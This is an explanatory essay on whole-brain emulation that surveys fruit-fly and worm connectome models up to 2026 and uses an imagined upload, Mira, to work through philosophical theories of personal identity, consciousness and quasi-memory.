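# Uploads and the People They Are Copied From: Identity, Reflection on Values, and Power

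## What an upload is, and four questions about who it is

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being, and in 2026 people publicly argued about whether anybody had made one of a fly. The subject involves both neuroscience, to determine whether such a model is possible, and philosophy, to determine who or what the model would be. The original is the biological person whose brain supplies the data, whether or not that person survives the process.

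### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. Researchers first record activity in the living brain, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how readily each neuron fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. They map its structure after death by preserving the brain chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons form synapses (signalling contacts) with which others. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them against the recordings, run the model on a computer and give it a simulated or robotic body.

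Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which would write much as the diarist writes. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

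In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three ways to upload a brain. Destructive uploading is the procedure just outlined, in which technicians freeze or fix the brain, slice it up, and build the model from what they find. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to individual neurons, learn to do what each one does, and then replace it, until no biological neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading leaves the original alive beside the upload. It would require either brain imaging that could capture individual synapses from outside the skull or devices that learn from neurons without replacing them. Chalmers did not expect such imaging soon, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe mapping at the level of synapses as inherently destructive, so nondestructive uploading is among the most remote kinds. It also raises the sharpest questions about identity, because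 it leaves two people where there was one.

### How far the work had come by late 2026

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A Berkeley group built a model on that wiring the same year. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates the model's measured inputs from its assumptions. The layout and the number of contacts between cells came from the map. Each synapse's chemical type was a machine-learning guess based on the images. Every neuron was given the same firing threshold and time constants, since nobody can measure these cell by cell. The model is crude, but it can compute a response to input. When its sugar-sensing neurons receive current, activity spreads through several synapses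 to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When experimenters activated the corresponding cells in living flies, some of the model's predictions held and others failed.

In a 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing some 120,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 identified cells. Storing images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

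In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company's next goal was a mouse brain within two years. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest, describing the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and crediting the connectome and brain models to other groups. One critique, Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asked how the model brain could steer a body when nobody seemed to have modelled the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, of 3 September 2026, announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, so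 the cord's wiring, at least, is now available. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect the wiring map for a mouse alone to take another 10 to 15 years, which makes Eon's goal of a working emulation in two years hard to believe.

### Why nobody can say how much detail is enough

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Recent models reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that attempts to emulate its brain activity have been unsuccessful. He concludes that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report an experiment that helps explain why. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and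 measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside the synapses.

The model therefore has to include more than the wiring, but researchers disagree about how much more. The candidates include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, the rules by which synapses change with use, and perhaps the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as strictly empirical and still open.

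It is also a question about money. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that human uploading will one day work and ask what people would then have to trade away. They define fidelity as the degree to which the upload's characteristics correspond to those of the person scanned. Almost every increase in fidelity adds expense. For instance, a model advances in small steps of simulated time, and halving the step to gain accuracy typically doubles the computation. But skimping on fidelity harms the upload, which would wake with amnesia if the tracing software overlooked synapses that hold a memory.

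Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity with a battery of tests that covers the network's firing patterns, mazes, vocabulary and the recall of private memories, among other things. An upload should match the original person's results rather than score highly, so the upload of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. They concede that no standard battery exists and that nobody has settled what result would count as a pass. They also recognize that becoming an upload would itself change a person's needs and goals. An upload that differs from its original after a year might be a poor copy, or a good copy of somebody who is adjusting to the loss of her body. They suggest testing straight after the procedure, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

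They ask for tests of the network as well as of behaviour, and a deliberately absurd experiment shows why both are necessary. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking was no evidence that the model captured the biology of either animal. Similarly, an upload could pass for the original in conversation while something quite different was going on inside it. The Transmitter reported that Brunton had posted the first version of the paper in response to Eon's video. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, concluded from the fly episode that the field should agree on definitions and criteria of success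 before anyone claims to have met them.

Even if people agreed on the criteria, buyers would want different things. Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to sell uploads at different prices and levels of detail, and they worry that people with cheap uploads would live with mental impairments that the rich could avoid. A model good enough to do someone's job might be far from good enough to preserve her memories of her mother. So "the upload" of a person could be any of several quite different minds.

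### Being someone and being exactly like someone

Even if an upload is perfectly faithful, it might not be the person who was scanned, because "the same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, but if you spend one, you still have the other. Each coin is numerically identical only to itself. Chalmers makes the point with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and, Chalmers thinks, the same kinds of conscious experience. But if someone kills the twin, Chalmers lives, and if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival is at best a consolation. So copying a person's organisation is not enough by itself to guarantee that the copy is that person. Whether something else about uploading could guarantee it depends on which theory of personal identity is true.

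Suppose a company scans the brain of Mira, who is 50, using a future method that doesn't harm her. She goes home, and that evening the company starts her upload on its own machines. The upload remembers lying down in the scanner and everything before it, just as Mira does. The sponsor, who commissioned the upload and paid for it, is Mira in one version of the story and the company in the other. The scan, the machines and the mind that wakes up are the same in both versions.

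People who ask "is it really her?" about Mira's upload may be asking any of four things:

1. Is the upload Mira, in the sense of numerical identity?
2. Does the upload take itself to be Mira? (Self-identification.)
3. Do other people take it to be Mira? (Recognition.)
4. Who has authority over it, meaning a right to decide for it, and who controls it, meaning the practical ability to start, stop, copy or alter it?

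No single answer settles all four questions, and small changes to Mira's story are enough to make the answers differ.

When Mira's upload wakes, nobody has told it that the scan worked. It assumes that it is Mira and wonders why the room looks different. Mira, meanwhile, is at home making supper. Chalmers describes a similar pair, BioDave and DigiDave, and says that BioDave will naturally think that he is the original and that DigiDave is at best a copy. If he is right, Mira's upload is sincere but mistaken when it identifies itself as Mira.

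An upload could also make the opposite mistake and deny being the original person when it is. Suppose Mira chooses gradual replacement instead, and that people do in fact survive it. She has always believed that a person lasts only as long as her living brain, so when the last neuron is gone, she announces that Mira has died and that she is a machine with Mira's memories.

Other people can disagree with the upload, and with one another, about who it is. If the biological Mira in the first story died five years later, her daughter might keep phoning the upload and calling it Mum, while the bank closed Mira's account and the upload preferred a new name. None of these responses would establish whether the upload is numerically identical to Mira. Chalmers notes that we would naturally give Dave's house and friends to BioDave and explain this by saying that BioDave is Dave. That explanation may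 be right, but a court could award him the house simply because the house needs one owner and he was living there.

Finally, even if the upload, Mira's family and the courts all agree that the upload is Mira, an engineer at the company can still pause it overnight, because their agreement doesn't change who controls the machines. This is true even if Mira paid for everything and her contract gives her the right to decide. Linssen and Koene suggest that the law could give an emulated person ownership of the hardware that runs her, much as people own their bodies. That would bring authority and control closer together. Without some such rule, an upload that wants to move to another operator needs the current one to cooperate, and it may have nowhere to go if the model runs only on that operator's special hardware.

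### The assumption that the upload is conscious

Mira's story assumes that her upload is conscious, which many people would deny. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it runs on. Chalmers cautiously sides with the functionalists. His main argument is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, but her consciousness must either vanish at a single step, fade gradually, or stay. It is very hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end it. If it faded, a person who was reasoning normally would be badly wrong about her own experience, insisting that she saw in full colour when most of the colour had gone. Chalmers concludes that her consciousness most plausibly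 stays.

A biological theorist can accept the strange conclusion that consciousness would fade during the replacement, and Chalmers grants that this remains logically possible. His argument also concerns only perfect replacements, so it would need further work to cover an upload that leaves out half the chemistry. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, thinks that even a complete map of the brain and its interactions would not easily explain why anyone feels anything. His colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper allows that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but sees no agreed way to measure whether it is.

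From here on, we will assume that Mira's upload is conscious and is a good enough copy to have her memories, character and values when it wakes. If it is not conscious, there may be no one there who could be Mira, or who could wrongly believe they were. Even then, her daughter might phone it, and the company would have the machine.

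## Whether an upload is the person who was scanned

Philosophers usually approach this question through teletransportation, which is easier to picture than uploading. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a traveller who presses a button to go to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like his. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button. Either he is the traveller, or the traveller died and he is someone else with the traveller's memories.

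Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises the same problem of identity as teletransportation, and no new one, if computers can be conscious and the scan captures enough about the person. Chalmers also considers the two cases closely related. He adds that people who tie survival to biology will probably be pessimistic about teletransportation and even more so about uploading.

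In the harmless version of Mira's story, she goes home after the scan and her upload wakes up that evening. In the destructive version, the scanner takes her brain apart, and only the upload wakes up.

### What has to continue

On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as her psychology continues. Mira has many direct connections to herself last week: she remembers what she did, holds most of the same beliefs and is carrying out intentions she formed then. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) explains that, in Parfit's account, many such connections make for strong psychological connectedness. Connectedness weakens over the decades, and at 50 Mira may remember nothing from when she was four. But each month connects strongly to the next, so a chain of overlapping connections, called psychological continuity, links the child to the woman of 50. The same kind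 of chain links Mira through the scan to the upload, whose memories and intentions come from her brain. So on this view, Mira survives the destructive scan as her upload.

On the biological view, a person survives only as long as her living brain or body does. The woman making supper is therefore Mira and the upload is not, and a destructive scan kills Mira however good the upload is. Walker calls this position somaticism and gives three cases against it.

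In one of Walker's thought experiments, aliens who can see the future tell you that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. You would survive but lose many of your memories and some of your intelligence. The aliens can instead make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies can go on living. Most of the people Walker asked wanted the replica to live. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that you would rather live with the damage than die, and he concludes that anyone who still prefers the replica must expect to survive as the replica. But it is hard to stop caring about your family and your work, so people's answers may not be purely selfish. Walker's polling was informal, and it also found that most of his friends and students would refuse to enter Parfit's teletransporter, which counts against his conclusion.

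Walker then imagines scientists discovering that alien machines vaporise everyone's body each night and leave an exact replica in the bed, to protect us from deadly radiation. If the biological view is right, nobody would be more than a day old. Walker doubts that anyone would conclude that she had no children and no valid driving licence. He is probably right about how people would behave, but a biological theorist can reply that the replicas would have good reason to carry on as parents and drivers whether or not they were the original people.

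In Walker's remaining case, which concerns the law, a man commits murder and steps into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. If the courts accept the biological view, the murderer is dead and the replica is innocent, so anyone who expects to survive the machine can kill without fear of punishment. Walker suggests that when the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, we may let such consequences decide. But a legislature could make replicas answer for their originals' crimes without taking a view on identity. The danger he describes is a reason to write the law carefully, but I don't think it gives us any reason to believe that the replica is the murderer.

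Closest-continuer theorists, such as Robert Nozick, take a position in between. They hold that a person survives as whoever is later most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough. On this view, Mira survives in the harmless version as the woman at home, who has her body as well as her mind, and in the destructive version as the upload.

Biological and closest-continuer theorists agree that if the scan leaves Mira unharmed, she is the woman at home and the upload is somebody else. The answer is less clear on the psychological view, because one chain of psychological connections links the woman who was scanned to the woman at home, and another links her to the upload.

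### Two uploads and one Mira

The problem is easiest to see when the two successors are equals. Suppose that the scanner destroys Mira's brain and the company starts two uploads from the same scan, A and B, in separate but identical virtual rooms. Four claims then look true:

1. Whoever is psychologically continuous with Mira is Mira.
2. A and B are each psychologically continuous with Mira.
3. A is not B.
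4. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so if A is Mira and B is Mira, then A is B.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that A is Mira and B is Mira. Claim 4 then implies that A is B, which contradicts claim 3. At least one of the four claims must be false.

It is very hard to deny that A and B are two separate uploads, since the company can pause A while B goes on talking, and B can hear news that A never hears. It is also hard to deny that both are continuous with Mira, since the company made them in the same way from the same scan. The remaining options are to deny the link between continuity and identity or to deny the logic of identity itself.

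Biological theorists hold that neither upload is Mira, because psychological continuity isn't enough to make an upload the same person. A drawback of this view is that even a single perfect upload would mean her death. The view also doesn't avoid the problem of branching entirely, because branching can happen without computers. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of Mira's brain into separate bodies, where each half works well and keeps many of her traits. Anyone who thinks that Mira goes wherever her living brain goes now has two candidates for who she is.

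Closest-continuer theorists keep the link but add the condition that nobody else has an equal or better claim. A single upload would be Mira, but if there were two equal uploads, neither would be. Suppose A is about to wake, and an engineer in another building is deciding whether to start B. Mira survives only if he doesn't, even though A is the same either way. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this. Walker considers picking the real Mira by lottery, but objects that a lottery would have nothing to do with what the uploads are like.

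Walker's own solution is that "Mira" is ambiguous. Your copy of *Hamlet* and mine are two tokens of one type, the play. Walker thinks a person is also a type, and a particular brain and body is a token of it. If the four claims concern tokens, claim 1 is false, because neither upload is the token that the scanner destroyed. If they concern types, claim 3 is false, because A and B are the same type. Either way there is no contradiction. In the harmless version, the woman at home has the better claim to be Mira, since she is both the same token and the same type as the Mira who arrived for the scan.

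Walker accepts that a destructive scan involves a real loss, since a token of Mira ends. He thinks this explains why people won't give up their bodies to save three weeks on a spaceship but might to avoid a stroke. For him, a much longer life and a better mind could be worth the loss.

This view has two serious difficulties. First, a play survives the burning of one of its copies, but Mira might mind very much that this token of her is about to end. As with Chalmers's twin, the survival of something exactly like her may not be her own survival. Second, people change, whereas the words of *Hamlet* stay the same. After a week A and B have different memories. If the type includes those memories, A and B are no longer of the same type, and neither are Mira at 50 and Mira at 51. If the type is loose enough to allow for a year's change, we need to know how much change is too much, which is very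 close to the question we started with. Walker deals with divergence by considering the instant at which the replicas wake, before they have had different experiences, but this only postpones the difficulty.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend another answer, branching identity, which Michael Cerullo set out in a 2015 paper. On this account, a mind can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to be the continuation of the original. A and B both continue Mira, but they are different people. In the harmless version, the woman at home and the upload have equal claims to be Mira's continuation, although only the woman has Mira's body.

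If "continues Mira" means "is identical with Mira", defenders of branching identity have to give up transitivity. Wiley and Koene point out that personal identity already seems less than transitive. They cite Thomas Reid's 1785 example of an old man who remembers his middle age, when he remembered his boyhood, but who no longer remembers his boyhood. Overlapping chains of memory solve Reid's problem but not the problem of A and B, because a relation that one thing can have to two different things is not numerical identity. It seems better to read branching identity as a claim about descent, as when a road forks and both branches continue it. Claim 4 is then safe, claim 1 is false, and the account is very close to Parfit's.

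Parfit accepts that A and B can't both be Mira but denies that this should worry her. He argues that what matters in survival is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. He counts any cause as the right kind, including a scanner and a radio signal. Mira can stand in Relation R to two people at once, though she can't be identical with both. If the company had started only A, Parfit would have thought this about as good for her as ordinary survival. Starting B doesn't weaken her relation to A, so having two successors can't be as bad for her as death, even if neither of them is Mira.

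This reply is the simplest, because it doesn't need an exception for rivals or a new logic of identity, but Mira would find it hard to accept. Suppose that on the evening of the harmless scan somebody phones to tell her that she will die in the night but needn't be upset, because the upload is running well. If Parfit is right, she should be nearly as calm as someone about to fall asleep, but hardly anyone would be. Parfit compares attachment to one's particular body with attachment to a particular wedding ring, and a person who finds the comparison absurd will probably not accept the rest of his view. Chalmers also raises the practical worry that if the upload is as good a continuation of Mira as the woman at home, it is hard to say why only one of them should have Mira's rights.

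### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

Chalmers turns the harmless version into an argument against surviving the destructive one. With Mira in Dave's place, it runs:

1. When the scan leaves Mira alive, the upload is not Mira.
2. If the upload is not Mira when the scan leaves her alive, it is not Mira when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So when the scan destroys her brain, the upload is not Mira.

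The second step is plausible because the upload may be exactly the same in both cases. Closest-continuer theorists reject it for the reason given earlier. One could instead reject the first premise and say that the upload is Mira even while she is at home. But the woman at home has at least as good a claim to be Mira, so she and the upload would have to be one person, even though one is making supper while the other wonders why the room looks different. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the harmless scan as fission, the splitting of one person into two. On this view, Mira survives as both of them in the sense that matters, even if she is identical with neither, and she need not be alarmed by the destructive version.

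He also gives an argument for survival that starts from gradual replacement. Suppose technicians replace one percent of Mira's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, and finish after 100 months.

1. After each month's replacement, the person is the same as she was before it.
2. If she is the same person after every replacement, the person at the end is Mira.
3. So the person at the end is Mira.

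The second step relies on the transitivity of identity, which also caused trouble for the psychological view. A pessimist can resist the conclusion by saying that one of the replacements kills Mira. Chalmers then divides that one percent into smaller and smaller steps, until the pessimist has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. Neurons die in everybody's brain, so in that case we might all be dying without noticing. The pessimist could instead say that Mira survives each month to a high degree but the losses add up, so the procedure kills her slowly. Chalmers finds it hard to see why anyone should believe this, and adds that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then raise the same fear.

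His case is stronger if Mira stays conscious throughout. Replacing one neuron or a small group wouldn't interrupt her consciousness. If her consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout, so there is a single stream of consciousness and the original person survives. I think the step to a single stream needs care. If streams of consciousness can fork, each branch could be continuous with what came before, and there would be more than one stream at the end. But nothing forks in ordinary gradual replacement, so the argument is strong there.

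Chalmers then speeds things up. If Mira would survive a replacement that took years, it is hard to see why hours should be different, and after that minutes and seconds. At the limit the technicians replace everything at once:

1. Mira survives gradual uploading.
2. If she survives gradual uploading, she survives instant destructive uploading.
3. So she survives instant destructive uploading.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to preserving identity. Many people feel this way about the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one by one over the years. They call the result the same ship, but they call a duplicate built from scratch a new one. Chalmers doubts that we can learn much from ships, since the question about the ship may be a matter of words, while the question about Mira seems to be about more than that.

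The arguments for and against survival have opposite conclusions, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers doesn't claim to know which premise is false. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and quite confident that it is the safest kind of uploading.

### Whether going slowly helps

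Wiley and Koene deny that gradual replacement has any such advantage. They are responding to people who believe that Mira would survive gradual replacement but die in a destructive scan, even if both procedures worked perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures end with exactly the same object, an artificial brain with one tiny device for each neuron. They then imagine an intermediate procedure, in which the devices first learn what every neuron does and then all take over at once.

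They begin with distance, which seems to be the difference between this switch and scan-and-copy. The switch leaves everything inside Mira's head, whereas the scanner's copy wakes up across the room. But a device can't be in the same place as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's job has to move roughly 10 to 100 microns. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If Mira can survive that, it's hard to believe that a few metres would kill her. Someone who disagrees must name a fatal distance, or explain how a nearby replica could be 80 percent Mira when an identical one further away is only 30 percent Mira.

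Next they compare the switch with slow replacement, which would still be fast. To finish in 100 days, working day and night, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Finishing in one day would require a million every second. Again, nobody can say at what rate Mira would start to die, or how identical brains could contain different proportions of her.

Wiley and Koene distinguish this argument from the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap. Everyone agrees, they say, that a large mound differs from a single grain, but the two sides dispute whether slow replacement differs from scan-and-copy. They therefore think we should choose the simpler theory, which treats the two procedures alike. This supports only the conclusion that a person survives both procedures or neither. Wiley and Koene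 recommend "both", partly because we readily accept that a book survives in new copies.

I find these arguments convincing about distance but much less so about speed. They rely heavily on the fact that the two procedures produce identical brains, but, as with Chalmers's twin, being exactly alike isn't enough for numerical identity, which can depend on history. The speed of replacement also affects whether new parts ever work alongside old ones. At 10,000 neurons a second, each new device joins a working brain in which nearly everything else carries on as before, whereas a single switch replaces everything at once.

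A pessimist can say that Mira survives because of this overlap, without having to say exactly how much of it she needs. Wiley and Koene would call this speculation because no examination of the finished brain could confirm it, but no such examination could confirm that Mira had survived, either. Whoever is right, Mira would have reason to choose gradual replacement over scan-and-copy if both were available and equally faithful, because gradual replacement is no worse for her survival on any of these theories and may be better.

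### Replicas built from recordings

Suppose instead that the copy is incomplete. Nobody scans Mira, and the company trains a chatbot on twenty years of her emails, videos and internet searches. Researchers have already built a crude version of this. Karpus and Strasser describe a project in which Strasser and others, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's consent, further trained the language model GPT-3 on his writings. Experts on his work had difficulty telling the model's answers to philosophical questions from his own, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. After Dennett died, the team deleted the model, as they had agreed with him.

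Karpus and Strasser use Parfit's ideas to ask how such a replica relates to the person. They first imagine a faulty teletransporter that changes only the traveller's favourite flavour of ice cream, and nobody would say that this traveller has died. But if Angela Merkel steps in and someone with Donald Trump's psychology steps out, Merkel is gone. In some cases between these extremes, we could know every fact about the traveller's brain, body and mind and still have no answer to whether the same person stepped out. Parfit calls such a question empty, meaning that to answer it is to decide how to use a word.

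Since connectedness comes in degrees, Karpus and Strasser propose that a person's continued existence does too. Their range runs from a replica with everything that makes up Mira's psychology to one with only a few of her beliefs and habits, which they call a sliver of her personhood. They think chatbots will most likely have weaker connections to the people they imitate than those people have to themselves at different times, though for an advanced chatbot, whether it is the same person might be an empty question.

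They leave open whether an unconscious chatbot could carry on even a small part of Mira. If psychological connections require conscious experience, it can't, though it could still pass her beliefs on to people who talked to it, as a book passes on its author's. If the connections don't require consciousness, the chatbot itself might count as a small extension of her.

Karpus and Strasser acknowledge that this view may count too much as survival. If influence is enough for part of a person to survive, then slivers of Parfit live on in his readers, and slivers of Jesus and Muhammad in their followers. They allow that a reader may conclude that something has gone wrong, or may add a requirement such as consciousness or the ability to form one's own beliefs. They also consider accepting the implication, since a sliver is far less than a person.

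I think counting shared beliefs is the wrong way to judge survival, because it makes a good imitation look more like survival than it is. Mira's daughter may have picked up her mother's views about money, but this gives Mira no reason to expect, even slightly, to have any of her daughter's experiences. A chatbot that has read Mira's email about being nervous on her wedding day has information about her memory, but not the memory itself.

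Chalmers considers reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI uses brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony to reconstruct something close to a functional duplicate of the original brain. He thinks we should judge whether the result is the original person largely as we would for an ordinary upload from a scan. An optimist might compare the process to waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would see the result as another copy. On Parfit's view, it doesn't matter that the duplicate was produced indirectly.

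The AI would have to guess where the records had gaps. Suppose it gave the reconstructed Mira a memory of a childhood picnic that nobody had ever recorded, and the guess happened to be right. The picnic wouldn't have caused the memory, so the memory wouldn't count as a connection to Mira even if any kind of cause is enough. Two equally accurate reconstructions could therefore preserve different amounts of Mira, if one relied on lucky guesses where the other had evidence.

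### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2014) questioned 931 professional philosophers in November 2009 for the first PhilPapers survey, and published the results in *What do philosophers believe?*. In Chalmers's rounded figures, 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. Another 12 percent favoured a "further-fact" view, on which identity depends on something beyond the physical and psychological facts, such as having the same soul. When asked about the teletransporter, 38 percent thought that the traveller survives and 31 percent that he dies. Those with a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 percent to 22, while those with a biological view chose death by 70 percent to 12.

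The organisers ran a second survey in October and November 2020, inviting a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. This time 43.7 percent favoured a psychological view, 19.1 percent a biological view and 14.9 percent a further-fact view. On the teletransporter, 35.2 percent answered "survival" and 40.1 percent "death". The shift towards "death" since the first survey is weak evidence that opinion changed, because the organisers had also changed how they counted people who skipped a question or didn't know the subject.

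In 2020 they also asked about uploading, which they described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Among those who gave an answer, 27.5 percent (279 people) accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2 percent (551 people) death. Only a sixth of the respondents were required to answer, and the rest could choose whether to. The volunteers don't seem to have distorted the result much, since those required to answer gave similar answers.

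Philosophers were therefore much more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, perhaps partly because many of them doubt that an emulation would be conscious. In the same survey, only 33.0 percent favoured functionalism about consciousness, and only 39.2 percent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. Someone who thinks that an upload feels nothing will naturally answer "death", whatever her theory of identity. So some of the 54.2 percent who answered "death" might not say that Mira had died if they were sure that her upload was conscious.

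## Whether an upload would take itself to be the person scanned

When Mira's upload first runs, its latest memory is of lying in the scanner. It remembers booking the appointment and being nervous in the taxi. It answers to "Mira" and plans to phone a daughter it remembers raising. It also holds whatever beliefs Mira had that morning about copies of people. She may not have thought much about them, since most people never have to decide whether a copy of them would be them.

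The upload will also feel as if it has carried on. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he splits his mind, works on a different calculation with each half, and reunites the halves to write up the better answer. He would notice that half his visual field had gone, but he wouldn't experience the split, because each stream of thought would seem to follow on from the single stream before it. Similarly, in Mira's case, the woman who gets up from the scanner and the upload that wakes in the evening both feel that they came through the scan, so neither can tell from this feeling whether she is Mira.

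### Memories that may be someone else's

A person who remembers doing something doesn't normally have to ask who did it. *Persons and Their Pasts* (Shoemaker 1970) compares two memories of somebody shouting that Johnson should be impeached. If you remember John shouting it, your memory of the scene could be accurate and you could still be wrong about who shouted, because the man might have been John's double. If you accurately remember shouting it yourself, you can't make that mistake. Shoemaker calls this immunity to error through misidentification. Memory has this immunity because a person can only remember, in the ordinary sense, events that she herself was aware of at the time.

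He then asks what would happen without that requirement. In his terms, a person quasi-remembers an event if her knowledge of it is like memory and somebody or other was aware of the event when it happened. In Parfit's version, which builds in a causal link, a person quasi-remembers an experience when:

1. she has a belief about a past experience that seems to her like a memory;
2. someone did have that experience;
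3. her belief depends on the experience in the same way, whatever that is, as a memory does.

Ordinary memories meet all three conditions, so they are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. The upload's memory of Mira's wedding meets the first two, and it meets the third as long as passing through a scanner doesn't spoil the causal link. It is also what Shoemaker calls a memory from the inside, meaning a memory of getting married rather than of watching somebody get married. All this is true whether or not the upload is Mira.

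Parfit thinks it is a mistake to object that the upload remembers its own wedding, not just a wedding. The memory presents the experience of getting married, but people automatically add the claim that the person now remembering is the person who got married. They are justified in adding it only because nobody in fact has quasi-memories of other people's lives. If such memories became common, Parfit expects that they would come in a more guarded form: "Someone—probably I—did that."

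Philosophers wanted the concept of quasi-memory to answer an objection to memory-based theories of personal identity. John Locke explained personal identity through consciousness of the past, and Joseph Butler objected that this was circular, because remembering doing something already implies being the person who did it. Quasi-memory has no such implication, so a theory of identity can use it without circularity. John McDowell has argued that theories based on quasi-memory are still open to the kind of objection Butler raised. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) answers him using a distinction between two types of immunity to error through misidentification. Even if McDowell is right, an upload can use the concept more modestly, to rely on its memories of the past while it asks whose past it was.

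Shoemaker also thinks that, even in a world where minds sometimes branch, quasi-remembering an action from the inside creates a presumption that one did it oneself. The presumption stands until there is evidence that the causal chain behind the memory has branched. An upload that had never heard of scanning could therefore reasonably think it was Mira. But Mira's upload remembers agreeing to a scan and knows that the company planned to start an upload that evening. If it wakes in a room that looks just like the recovery room, it should take seriously the possibility that it is the upload.

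Shoemaker's discussion of places helps explain the upload's predicament. Someone may accurately remember an explosion in front of a building but be wrong about which building it was, because an identical one stands elsewhere. We normally dismiss this worry because we know there are no duplicates anywhere the person has been. People don't normally need to rule out duplicates of themselves before saying "I" about a remembered action, but an upload does. Suppose Mira spilt coffee in her kitchen last Tuesday, and the company has also built a virtual copy of the kitchen. The upload can accurately describe the spill but wrongly believe that it spilt the coffee itself, in the virtual kitchen.

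### What a faithful copy will say

In 2025, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving the person later. They asked whether a whole-brain emulation would be a genuine revival. One respondent answered that "Identity is as identity does", and pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for uploading would go on being enthusiastic, simply because it was faithful. Applied to Mira, the argument runs:

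1. A faithful upload responds to news as Mira would have responded to it.
2. Mira expects to survive uploading, so if she woke up and learned that she was now an upload, she would say that she had survived.
3. So when her upload learns that it is an upload, it will say that it has survived.

The respondent also drew a less cheerful consequence from the same reasoning. Suppose that Tomas, who has always thought that a copy of a person is somebody else, undergoes a destructive scan on the same day, under protest. Unless he had come to terms with the idea beforehand, his upload will be distressed to discover that it is an upload. Instead of thanking the staff, as Mira's upload does, it will ask them to tell Tomas's family that he is dead.

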